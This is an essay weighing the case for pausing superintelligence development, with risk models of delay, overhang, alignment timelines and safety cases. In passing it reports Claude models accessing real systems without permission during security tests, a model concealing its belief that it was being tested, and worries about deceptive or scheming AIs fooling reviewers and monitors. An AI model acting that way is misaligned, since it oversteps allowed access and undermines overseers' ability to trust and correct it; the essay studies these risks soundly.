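A long run of safe years is weak evidence that a state is secure. After *n* years without a catastrophe, people can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk was below about 3/*n*. Ord reasons similarly that because humans have survived natural risks for some 2,000 centuries, the risk from them should be below about one in 1,000 per century. Confirming a yearly risk below one in 10 million this way would take about 30 million years, and a new invention could make the old record irrelevant.

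Near misses are more informative than a count of catastrophes. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to fire a nuclear torpedo. The flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked him out of it. Nobody died, so such a count would leave this event out. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but Convergence Analysis denies that nuclear deterrence is a secure state, because deterrence works only if leaders behave rationally.

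People would have to judge how the safeguards work and what would have to go wrong for them to fail. It would be a good sign if no single leader, company or AI system could bring them down, and if honest reporting showed that near misses were becoming rarer. It would be a better sign if the safeguards had already survived a change of government, a serious international crisis and the arrival of a dangerous new technology.

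Good behaviour by a superintelligence would be harder to interpret. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warns in the Transformer article that systems more powerful than humans may be able to hide their actions or deceive people about them. Researchers would need a way to check the system's aims without relying on its cooperation.

Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, regards safety as a never-ending task for institutions. A practical reason to agree is that experts could declare the world secure and be wrong. Suppose they are 90% sure that it is secure, but the risk is 0.1% a year if they are wrong. That 10% chance of error adds about 6 percentage points to the total risk over 1,000 years, and nearly 10 in the long run, unless people notice the mistake and can still restore the safeguard.

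## Does delay reduce total risk if a secure state is never reached?

A delay can't prevent catastrophe forever if the yearly risk never falls towards zero. It could still lower the risk over the next century or give people more years before catastrophe happens, depending on where the danger comes from.

State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition, while the transition risk of building superintelligence is incurred once. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a dangerous operation on someone with severe heart disease. Every day without the operation carries a small risk of death (a state risk), and the operation carries a large one (a transition risk). It may be worth waiting for a more skilful surgeon, but the daily risk of death continues in the meantime.

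### Why standing still can be dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slowing technology usually makes long-term survival less likely. They treat the hazard rate as a curve over time. The area under the curve, *X*, replaces the sum of yearly risks, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−*X*).

If technology stops at a level where the yearly risk is above zero, the risk curve stays flat forever and the area under it is infinite, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Going back to a time that looks safer wouldn't help. A world reset to 1924 would largely have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if it were reset enough times, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

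Suppose that the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Each level of technology then adds its yearly risk, multiplied by the time the world spends there, to the area under the risk curve. If a dangerous stretch carries a risk of 0.2% a year and lasts 50 years, it adds 0.1 to the area, for a total risk of 9.5%. At twice the speed, the world gets through in 25 years and the total risk is 4.9%. People living through the faster version might see the danger rise sharply and think the speed was a mistake, even though it lowered the total risk. But if no safe level lies beyond the dangerous stretch, the area is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero at either speed.

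The model so far gives no reason to expect a safe level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner provide one by adding a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk first rises and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, like the one economists have proposed for pollution. The risk falls fast enough for long-term survival only if the value of extra consumption drops steeply as people get richer.

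They illustrate the model with a yearly risk of about 0.1% today that begins to fall in roughly 25 years, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, freezing all technology at today's level for ten years would lower it by about 0.6 points. That loss would be small by comparison if the ten years reduced the risk from superintelligence by several points.

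Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model because it made consumption the source of the risk, whereas technology probably causes the worst dangers. The 2024 version ties the risk directly to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it withstands his objection. The model still assumes a planner who responds optimally. They acknowledge that bad enough policy could overturn their result, and they cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that real policy on existential risk is far from optimal.

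### Why a pause on AI is different

The argument is about speeding up or slowing down all technology together. A pause on frontier AI would hold back only one technology, while others, such as vaccines, could continue to improve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that choosing which technologies to speed up may reduce risk more than changing the overall pace.

They also give a counterexample in which faster growth makes catastrophe certain. Suppose danger grows with technology, while protective policies and tools improve over time regardless of how fast technology grows. Let the yearly risk be the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)², where *t* is time. If the level of technology is (1 + *t*)^0.5, the area under the risk curve is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5%. If it is (1 + *t*)^1.5, the area is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

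Treaties and inspection systems probably resemble these slow protections, because governments need years to negotiate and build them however capable AI is. Alignment research is a mixed case, because it takes time but researchers may also need advanced systems to study.

Transition risk weakens the argument further. In a model by the economist Chad Jones, developing technology is like playing Russian roulette. Someone who is going to pull the trigger ten times has the same chance of surviving however quickly they do it. Delay alone therefore doesn't reduce total risk, although stopping for good after the third pull would reduce it a great deal. Permanent stagnation is the safest course when the danger is purely transition risk, even though it makes catastrophe certain when the danger is state risk.

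Speed does matter if running many risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another. A reader of the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's related argument that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI. If that's right, slower growth gives safe AI a better chance.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (revised December 2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), transition risk can limit that rate, but the rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk. This is a good argument against stopping all technological growth forever, but it is much less relevant to holding back one dangerous technology for a decade.

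### The best time to launch

Suppose a launch of superintelligence today would end in catastrophe with probability *p*₀, and safety research lowers this risk at a rate *g* per year. After *t* years the launch risk is *p* = *p*₀e^(−*gt*). Suppose also that the world faces a background risk *m* per year from everything else, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and that a successful launch would end it. The chance that all goes well is the chance of reaching year *t* multiplied by the chance of a safe launch:

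e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*gt*)).

Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk by *gp* per year. It also exposes the world to background risk *m*, which matters only in the fraction 1 − *p* of cases where the launch would have succeeded. Waiting therefore pays as long as *gp* is greater than *m*(1 − *p*), which means until the launch risk has fallen to

*m* / (*g* + *m*).

This trade-off comes from a model by Binder (2021). As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Here, the rate of safety improvement is the proportional growth in the chance of a safe launch, *gp*/(1 − *p*).

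If the launch risk is 30% today and falls by 10% a year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the threshold is about 1% and the best delay is 34 years. If the background risk is 1% a year, the threshold rises to 9% and the best delay falls to 12 years. The table gives the best delay for several rates of progress, with the total risk from waiting and launching in brackets.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Background risk 0.1% a year | Background risk 1% a year |
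|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now (30%) | Launch now (30%) |
| 1% | 119 years (19%) | Launch now (30%) |
| 10% | 34 years (4%) | 12 years (19%) |
| 50% | 10 years (1%) | 5.5 years (7%) |

The effect of delay on total risk depends heavily on the rate of safety progress, which nobody knows. If that rate is zero, waiting only adds background risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines (2026)* reaches the same conclusion with a model of a single laboratory, in which a pause without learning only lengthens the exposure. If research does make progress, a pause can remove much more risk than it adds. In that model's starting case, a month of pause removes about 0.119 from the accumulated hazard still to come and adds about 0.002.

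The formula assumes that a successful launch leads to a perfectly secure state. Carlsmith thinks the years after safe superintelligence could still hold significant dangers of other kinds, in which case delay would add less risk. If a successful launch only halved the background risk, from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, each year of waiting would add half as much background risk, and the best delay in the 34-year example would grow to 41 years.

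Delay can greatly reduce the risk over a period that people care about, even when it can't change the eventual outcome. If a launch didn't reduce the background risk at all, no secure state would follow and the world would lose no safety by waiting. Launching after 34 years instead of today would then cut the total risk over the next century from 37% to 10%. Over ten thousand years, the total risk would be above 99.9% either way.

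Once launch risk is low, however, a long delay can be a mistake. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would keep a restraint in place until there is something like a formal proof of safety, because the world stays exposed to other catastrophes while it waits. The best time to end a delay also depends on whose survival counts. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would accept a launch risk of 9%, even if humanity as a whole faced a background risk of only 0.1% and should wait until launch risk fell to 1%.

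### Counting only people alive today

Individuals face a much higher yearly risk than humanity does, because everybody ages. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks what timing would be best for people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. The analysis is deliberately partial, and he doesn't treat it as a policy recommendation.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that a successful launch would hold their death rate at about that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of 1,400 years. On those numbers, launching immediately gives people more expected years of life than never launching unless the risk of killing everyone is above 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages about 40 years. If success added only 20 years of life, that threshold would be 33%.

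Launching later is often better than launching immediately. These are some of Bostrom's best delays when people value all future years of life equally:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
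| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the delays are under ten years. The longest occur at moderate rates of safety progress, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it unrewarding. Valuing later years less can change the answer a lot. With a 3% annual discount, the answer for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the answer would again be to launch now.

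Bostrom then lets the speed of safety progress vary. He expects a burst of progress once researchers have a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, because they could test that system and use it in their research. In one scenario, where the system already exists, launch risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, then 5% a year for five years. The best pause is then 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

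Bostrom advises moving quickly to AGI, then pausing before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." This advice depends on someone being able to pause at that point. Bostrom says the leading developers are only a few months apart, which leaves little time for any of them to pause alone.

People would prefer different launch dates. The old and the ill have more reason to want an early launch because they have less time to wait. Better medicine would make everyone more patient. If death rates fell before the launch to the level Bostrom expects afterwards, the best pause in the scenario above, with an 80% risk, would grow from 6.3 years to 18.

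A delay also postpones economic growth. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's work with a model in which AI raises growth to 30% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. In this model, the effect of a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth ranges from a loss of about 0.4% of the discounted value of the future to a gain of about 3.3%. The pause is most beneficial when people highly value additional wealth and the distant future.

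Carlsmith's main reply to Bostrom is that leaving out future people, when their entire future is at stake, is a "morally glaring omission". For humanity as a whole, he thinks the relevant background rate is the risk of other existential catastrophes, which he puts at about 0.1% a year. He also thinks Bostrom's death rate for individuals is too high. An average of 40 remaining years implies an annual risk of death of 2.5% if the risk is spread evenly, but about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. On either of his rates, a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from superintelligence by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, which he thinks would be quite easy for at least a few years.

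Carlsmith is right about the death rate for short delays, since Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day also comes to about 0.75% a year. With that rate in Bostrom's model, a 20% launch risk that falls by 10% a year would justify waiting about eleven years instead of eight months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, much of the apparent case for hurrying comes from assuming that deaths are spread evenly over the coming decades, when most of them will occur late.

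Both of Carlsmith's rates can change, though. The best delay will be shorter if existing AI makes biological weapons easier to produce during a pause, because that will raise the background risk, and longer if people use safe AI tools to strengthen their defences.

### Could a pause end in a worse race?

This section has so far assumed that launch risk only falls during a delay, but an overhang could raise it again. Suppose governments stop all progress in AI capabilities for five years, while better chips double computing power per dollar every two years. When the ban ends, the same budget would buy almost six times as much computing power, so developers could make several years' progress very quickly. Safety researchers would have less time with each new generation of models, and society would have less time to adapt.

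If progress caught up completely afterward, a pause might gain no time. If dangerous AI is ten years away, a pause takes up the first five, and developers return to the old trend two years after it ends, the dangerous system still arrives in year ten. If it had been three years away at the start, it would arrive just before year six, almost three years late. Overhang is therefore a stronger objection to an early pause than to one that starts when AI is close to the dangerous level.

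The race could also be more crowded after a delay. In *Agreements Have a Clock (2026)*, a model of AI restraint, if the leader pauses alone, a follower that starts six months behind overtakes it after about twelve months. That figure mostly reflects the catch-up speed the model assumes. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the chance that AGI leads to disaster rises. A pause that let several rivals catch up could therefore make disaster more likely. Bostrom adds that AI work might move underground or to less scrupulous countries, or into military projects if a ban exempts national security.

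The historical evidence for overhang is weak. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a 2023 post from the research group AI Impacts, describes a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped progress in a technology, its main input continued to improve, and rapid catch-up followed. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and record speeds rose very fast for two years but did not quite return to the old trend.

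The post gives several reasons why overhang is so rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled workers leave a banned field, and the workers are especially slow to return. AI is also one of the main markets for the chips it uses, so a pause in AI would probably slow chip development too. By contrast, racing cars had almost no influence on the market for jet engines.

These are good reasons not to treat overhang as the default, but they don't rule it out. Few of the technologies in the search had been stopped from outside and then fully released, so the search provided few real tests of overhang. AI developers could also continue to improve algorithms with little equipment, and a pause that failed suddenly would be more likely than a decades-long ban to leave investors and staff in place. Much depends on what the pause covers, since also stopping the production of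 AI chips would leave fewer of them available when it ends.

Some people argue for speeding up AI now to avoid an overhang and make later progress smoother. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that because AI progress compounds, a small early gain can bring the first lethal system, and with it the deadline for solving alignment, much closer. An overhang would also have to be large to cancel out the benefit of a productive pause. If research removed a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year, a five-year pause would reduce a 30% risk to 18%. The rush afterwards would then have to raise the risk by about two thirds to bring it back to 30%.

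### What a delay is worth if it solves nothing

Suppose the research fails and launching superintelligence carries a 30% risk of killing everyone, no matter how long people wait. A ten-year delay would give them up to ten more years of life in the 30% of cases that end badly, or almost three years each on average. About 7% of them would die of ordinary causes in the meantime and miss the benefits of a successful launch. If a successful launch gave people 1,400 years of life, as Bostrom assumes, the average loss would be about 70 years per person, far more than the gain. If it gave them ten extra years, the loss would be about six months. For people now alive, the value of an unproductive delay therefore depends mainly on how far superintelligence would extend life.

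Humanity as a whole can also last longer by waiting, even if it can't last forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if catastrophe is bound to happen eventually, faster progress may make it happen sooner. A civilisation that stays at a risk of 0.1% a year lasts 1,000 years on average, compared with 100 years for one that moves on to technologies with a risk of 1% a year.

Delay can also give people time to learn how dangerous a launch would be, even if nobody makes it safer. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 58%, for an average of 30%. If a few years of testing showed which it was, people could launch only in the 2% case, and the average risk from launching would fall from 30% to 1%. The world would still face the background risk if they held back.

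Real tests would be much less decisive. Bostrom models tests that a dangerous system can pass by luck, alongside continuing safety work. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average launch risk from 20% to 17%. In another, they shorten the pause by two years because good results allow an earlier launch. He concludes that a rule for responding to evidence is better than a fixed date, provided decision-makers follow it.

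Waiting also keeps a choice open, because superintelligence can still be launched later but may be impossible to take back once it has been. But a pause can close off other choices. Carlsmith points out that technical knowledge about safety is unlikely to get worse during a pause, whereas the concentration of power easily could. Bostrom warns that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the future in a more totalitarian direction.

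## How long would a pause have to last to solve alignment?

Developers train a modern AI system, a neural network made of billions of adjustable numbers, until it gives answers they like. They don't write its goals line by line, and nobody can tell from these numbers what the system will do next. To align it, researchers must make it do what people want even in situations unlike its training. They can't easily tell whether they have succeeded, because a system with bad aims could still behave well in tests. If the system is weak, people can find the mistake later and correct it, but Scher and colleagues think there is probably a point of no return, after which people could no longer correct mistakes.

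Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude that extra years alone won't be enough to align artificial superintelligence (ASI). In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough. Without retries, they think even three hundred years of theory would very likely produce the wrong answer. They give the example of astronomy, where scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun went round the Earth, until Galileo's telescope gave them evidence they couldn't ignore. Getting the equivalent evidence about superintelligence might kill everyone who could learn from it.

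If that's right, no pause is long enough by itself. But people can retry with systems too weak to take over, and learn from those failures. Much of the disagreement over how long a pause must last is about how far those lessons would carry over to a superintelligence.

### The published figures

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) says the time available for safety work depends on political will. Strong international cooperation might give ten years, and action by the American government one to three. A leading company acting alone would have only its lead of two to nine months. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes measures meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.

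| Who | How long | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Plan C | 2–9 months | One company uses up its lead, then hands the research to AI |
| Greenblatt, Plan B | 1–3 years | The American government secures a lead for safety work |
| Carlsmith | At least a few years, perhaps much longer | The easiest safety gains come first, and AI could do much of the work |
| Greenblatt, Plan A, and AI Futures Project | About 10 years | An international deal allows slow, closely watched development |
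| *A Narrow Path* | 20 years | Time for stable institutions and then a science of intelligence |
| AI Futures Project, "Plan S" | More than 25 years | A stricter alternative that the scenario's authors take seriously |
| Scher and colleagues | Until development is safe, possibly decades | The field is immature and neural networks are opaque |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No figure | People must first become smarter |

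Few of the figures in the table are estimates of how long alignment takes. Greenblatt's depend on who is willing to cooperate. The 20 years in *A Narrow Path* is how long its measures should hold, and some of that time would be spent building international institutions. Bostrom arrives at his best delays, mostly under ten years, by weighing the risk of a launch against the deaths of people who are waiting for it. The two ten-year figures are not independent, because Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040*. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, another co-author, puts the period at "maybe a decade or so", which sounds more like a round number than a calculated one. The table is therefore better evidence of how much time people hope to get than of how much they need.

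The word "pause" also means very different things in different proposals. Scher and colleagues want to halt all work that advances general AI. In *AI 2040*, AI keeps improving throughout the decade, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with one of its authors.

Scher and colleagues say that a halt "could mean decades", and they want an agreement that can last that long if necessary. In an online discussion of their proposal, one reader accepted that a halt might need to last decades, but not that it must. The reader thought a ban on AI research would badly slow alignment research too, and wanted researchers to keep working on the most capable models they could study safely. Someone replied that an international body could approve extra computing for researchers who showed that they needed it. They added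 that a deal might take three years to get started, and by then developers would probably have reached the limit of what was safe.

An agreement designed for decades can end early, so both could sign the same treaty. They would still disagree about what research it should allow, which affects how long solving alignment takes.

### What sets the length

Some research has to happen in order, because nobody can test an idea before someone has had it, or improve it before the results are in. Other work can be divided among researchers, so their number matters, and alignment has few. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 people work full time in the branch that breaks neural networks into parts to see how they function. Researchers also need capable models to study and to use as assistants, as well as enough computing power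 for experiments, and somebody has to check the answer they reach.

A rough formula shows how these combine. Let *W* be the total work in researcher-years, *N* the number of researchers and *v* their speed compared with a human's. Let *L* be the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, in years at human speed, and *F* the time for experiments and tests that no researcher can hurry. The project then takes about

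max(*W*/*Nv*, *L*/*v*) + *F*.

Suppose, for illustration, that solving alignment takes 6,000 researcher-years of work, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order takes ten years, and experiments add two more years.

| Researchers | Time to share out the work | Longest chain | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people | 30 years | 10 years | 2 years | 32 years |
| 2,000 people | 3 years | 10 years | 2 years | 12 years |
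| 10,000 copies of an AI, each ten times as fast as a person | 3 weeks | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |

The same research takes 32 years in the first case and three in the last. Hiring more researchers saves time only up to 600 people, because the chain takes ten years however many there are. Using AIs as researchers shortens the chain, because each one thinks faster, but experiments then take up most of the time, so making the AIs another ten times faster would save less than a year.

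Having people check the AIs' work could undo much of the gain. If checking took a tenth as much labour as doing the work, 200 people would need another three years. If it took half as much, they would need another 15, for a total of 18 years. The case for a short pause therefore depends heavily on good alignment research being much easier to recognise than to produce.

Carlsmith points out that a pause meant to make room for automated research must also allow enough computing to run it. With chips for only 100 of those AI researchers, that research would take six years and the whole project would take eight.

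### Leaving the work to AI

Carlsmith puts a lot of weight on automated research because he considers human researchers "too scarce and slow". But people would then be relying on AI systems to determine whether they can rely on AI systems.

To get round this, Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends handing the work to AIs that are only slightly above the minimum ability needed to automate safety research and strategy. Those AIs must not be scheming (secretly working against the people in charge), and they must be good at aligning the next generation of AIs, gaining more time for that work and making strategic decisions. Researchers would then need to align only a modestly capable system themselves, which is a smaller job than aligning a superintelligence.

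That helps explain the shortest figures in the table. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan in which developers start to pause once AIs reach a set level of ability and end the pause when they hand over to AIs. The developers keep some of their lead in reserve so that the AIs can proceed safely. Such a pause lasts until somebody can trust the first automated researchers, and most of alignment may still be unsolved when it ends.

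An *AI 2040* author, replying to a reader, agreed that making AIs philosophically competent enough for the job may be very difficult and may not happen by default. Geoffrey Irving is similarly unsure about the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence, which are broadly alike. According to Reed's introduction to a 2026 interview, Irving thinks the plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He also expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, which leaves little time to find such an argument.

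Recent failures bear on whether AIs would make good safety researchers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which its Claude models got into real computer systems without permission during security tests. The testers had deliberately turned off safeguards against hacking, and a faulty set-up gave the models access to the internet. Anthropic blames its own operational security and two alignment problems that it had described in earlier reports. These are motivated reasoning, or arguing towards a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An automated researcher with either fault might persuade itself, and then its supervisors, that a dangerous successor was safe.

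None of this stops the same AIs from doing a great deal of research under supervision, but it makes the larger allowances for checking their work more realistic than the smaller ones. On the illustrative numbers above, that means a pause of a decade or two rather than three years.

### Making people smarter first

Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to enhance human intelligence, because they think that even today's geniuses aren't clever enough to solve alignment.

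Carlsmith expects that solving alignment with enhanced human researchers would take more than a decade if it relied on biological brains. Scientists would have to find an enhancement method that works, create the enhanced people, and then wait for them to do the research. AI could speed up the search for a method, but the research would still depend on a small number of people thinking at biological speed. If the method worked on embryos, the wait would be much longer, since someone born in 2035 would turn 25 in 2060.

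Whole brain emulation, copying the working structure of a human brain into a computer, could avoid that delay. Emulated researchers could run fast and in many copies, as AI researchers can, and might keep human motives. Carlsmith thinks the technology is still quite far away. But he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a large increase in effort could speed it up a lot. He expects emulation to take longer than building capable automated researchers, even with plenty of help from AI, because it needs slow biological experiments.

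Readers of the AI Futures Project's scenario disagreed about whether enhancement belonged in the stricter Plan S. One thought it was the main reason to want the extra decades, and compared the decision to build superintelligence to an irreversible choice that nobody should make while drunk or tired. The reader added that, for all anyone knew, humanity could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon.

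One of the scenario's authors was less optimistic about enhancing human intelligence, because enhanced people might also race towards superintelligence and, being smarter, get there sooner. The author also thought that raising the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations (45 IQ points) was almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60, even if a ban held for a century. A small group of exceptionally gifted children could come sooner.

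Yudkowsky and Soares's own argument about retries is also a reason to doubt that enhancement puts a firm limit on how long the pause would have to last. Smarter researchers would still get only one chance with the first superintelligence. They might manage without the kind of evidence that finally settled the argument in astronomy, but only if they were far better than today's researchers at theory or at learning from weaker systems.

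### Does the research stall without new models?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would set alignment research back. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises her case and the debate around it. Before large language models existed, alignment researchers had little to experiment on. In Belrose's view, their armchair theories were often wrong and misled the field in ways that still confuse it. She feared that a pause would bring those conditions back. She also expected governments to vet safety experiments in case they made AI more capable, which would slow the work much as regulation slows medical research.

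Daniel Filan replied that some of the early theory had been right, and that Bostrom had described something like the direction alignment research later took. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes questioned how much the newer, experimental work had achieved. Belrose took it as good news that developers could train language models to refuse racist requests, but they thought such training might only teach a system to say nice things to the people with power over it. If they are right, a pause would interrupt less real progress than Belrose supposed.

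One reader of *AI 2040* went further, saying that computing power is basically useless for the theoretical work of MIRI and a few independent researchers, and would remain so for decades. If that is right, a halt would barely slow alignment research. But progress would then depend on a kind of research that has not yet produced a solution, though this is weak evidence against the approach if the problem is very hard.

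A compromise in the 2023 debate was the "surgical pause", which would start just before AI becomes dangerous. Researchers would then have the best models they can safely study, and a country two years ahead of its rival could pause for almost two years. But people may not recognise the right moment to pause until it has passed.

Belrose's objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. A pause then would have left researchers with GPT-4 and similar models of the time. A pause that began in December 2026 would leave them with far more capable systems, because a ban on training new models doesn't take away the old ones. The research would stall only after people had learned what they could from those systems.

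There is good evidence that they are a long way from that point. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate a language model's internal activity into ordinary English. One copy of the model describes the activity in writing, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. When Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The team also published trained versions for popular open models, which researchers could keep studying throughout a pause.

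Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, used to focus on fully understanding their mechanisms. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

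These changes suggest that neither team is relying on reaching a full understanding soon, but they don't prove that it would take decades. Both teams work at companies that release new models every few months, and Lindsey gives the growing need to investigate misbehaving models as one reason for the switch. Researchers who had twenty years without that pressure might well return to the older goal. The switch is therefore better evidence of what researchers can usefully do during a race than of how much they could do in a long pause.

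Lindsey also gives a reason not to wait for better models before pausing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Newer models may be more useful as research subjects and assistants, but researchers who rely on reading their reasoning can see less of what the models are doing.

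### Deciding that the pause can end

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and strong public support for building it. These conditions are easy to understand, and they keep the decision away from the companies that would profit. But as the example from astronomy shows, scientists can agree and still be wrong. Requiring consensus can also prolong a pause well after the evidence is good, if enough experts remain unconvinced.

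Belrose expected the question of when to lift a pause to become a culture war, almost unconnected to the state of safety research. David Manheim, who favours international regulation, was more hopeful after the same debate. He thought people disagreed mainly in their predictions rather than their values, and that most of the pessimists were open to evidence that a specific system was safe. If so, evidence could eventually lead the two sides to agree, at least among specialists.

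The step-by-step approvals that Carlsmith prefers would rest on safety cases, which are documented arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He thinks AI companies should have to make cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that a neutral body should have to approve them. The length of the pause is then the sum of many shorter waits. If there were eight levels between today's AI and superintelligence, and each needed six months of testing and review, the testing and review alone would take four years.

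The approach works only if reviewers can tell a good case from a bad one. *Pause For Thought* notes that a deceptive AI might fool its regulators, or be dangerous even inside a test. Reviewers would therefore want to look inside the system, using tools that researchers are still improving.

The secrets in a safety case are a further obstacle between rival countries. In Carlsmith's example, an American safety case goes to an international body with some Chinese staff, and the American government assumes that its algorithms leak immediately to any secret Chinese project. Each approval could therefore shorten the time the pause would hold.

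*AI 2040* avoids this by making all AI research public. Reviewers then have no secrets to leak, but the leading country has to give up its technical lead, which Carlsmith thinks its security services would find very hard to accept. Hidden projects would get the new methods too. One reader of the scenario proposed leaving dangerous discoveries unpublished and having the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. Another pointed out that if researchers found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it, and each could use it secretly.

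Countries could instead agree to stop without any procedure for starting again, which would protect their secrets but postpone deciding how the pause ends. Or one coalition could impose the pause and make all the decisions. It would have less need to share secrets with its rivals, but it would hold great power over them. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted checking or more neutral reviewers might work better. For example, software that both sides had inspected could examine a model and report only whether it had passed.

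Safety research itself is easier to share, because a country can publish a method for testing AI without revealing how it builds its own. Rivals could therefore make progress on alignment during a pause and still have no way to agree that the pause was over.

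## Would a plateau in AI capability last?

A plateau would need no agreement or policing, but how long it lasted would depend on why progress had stopped. One possibility is that current methods stop producing improvements. Today's leading systems learn largely from human writing, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that developers will exhaust the high-quality text later this decade. This kind of stall would end when somebody found a new method or another source of data, such as AI systems' own trial and error. Another possibility is that the inputs (money, chips, electricity and data) keep growing, but more slowly, in which case progress would slow rather than stop. The last possibility is a limit on how intelligent any machine can be. Only such a limit would be permanent, and it would protect people only if it lay below the level at which AI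 becomes dangerous.

### No plateau by December 2026

AI has not reached a general plateau. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that it had passed several proof-checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge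 and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because computers can check the answers, so progress could still stall in other fields. But recent gains go beyond mathematics. Genewein and colleagues also list a project that used AI to help translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In another, AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them.

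### Is there a ceiling near the human level?

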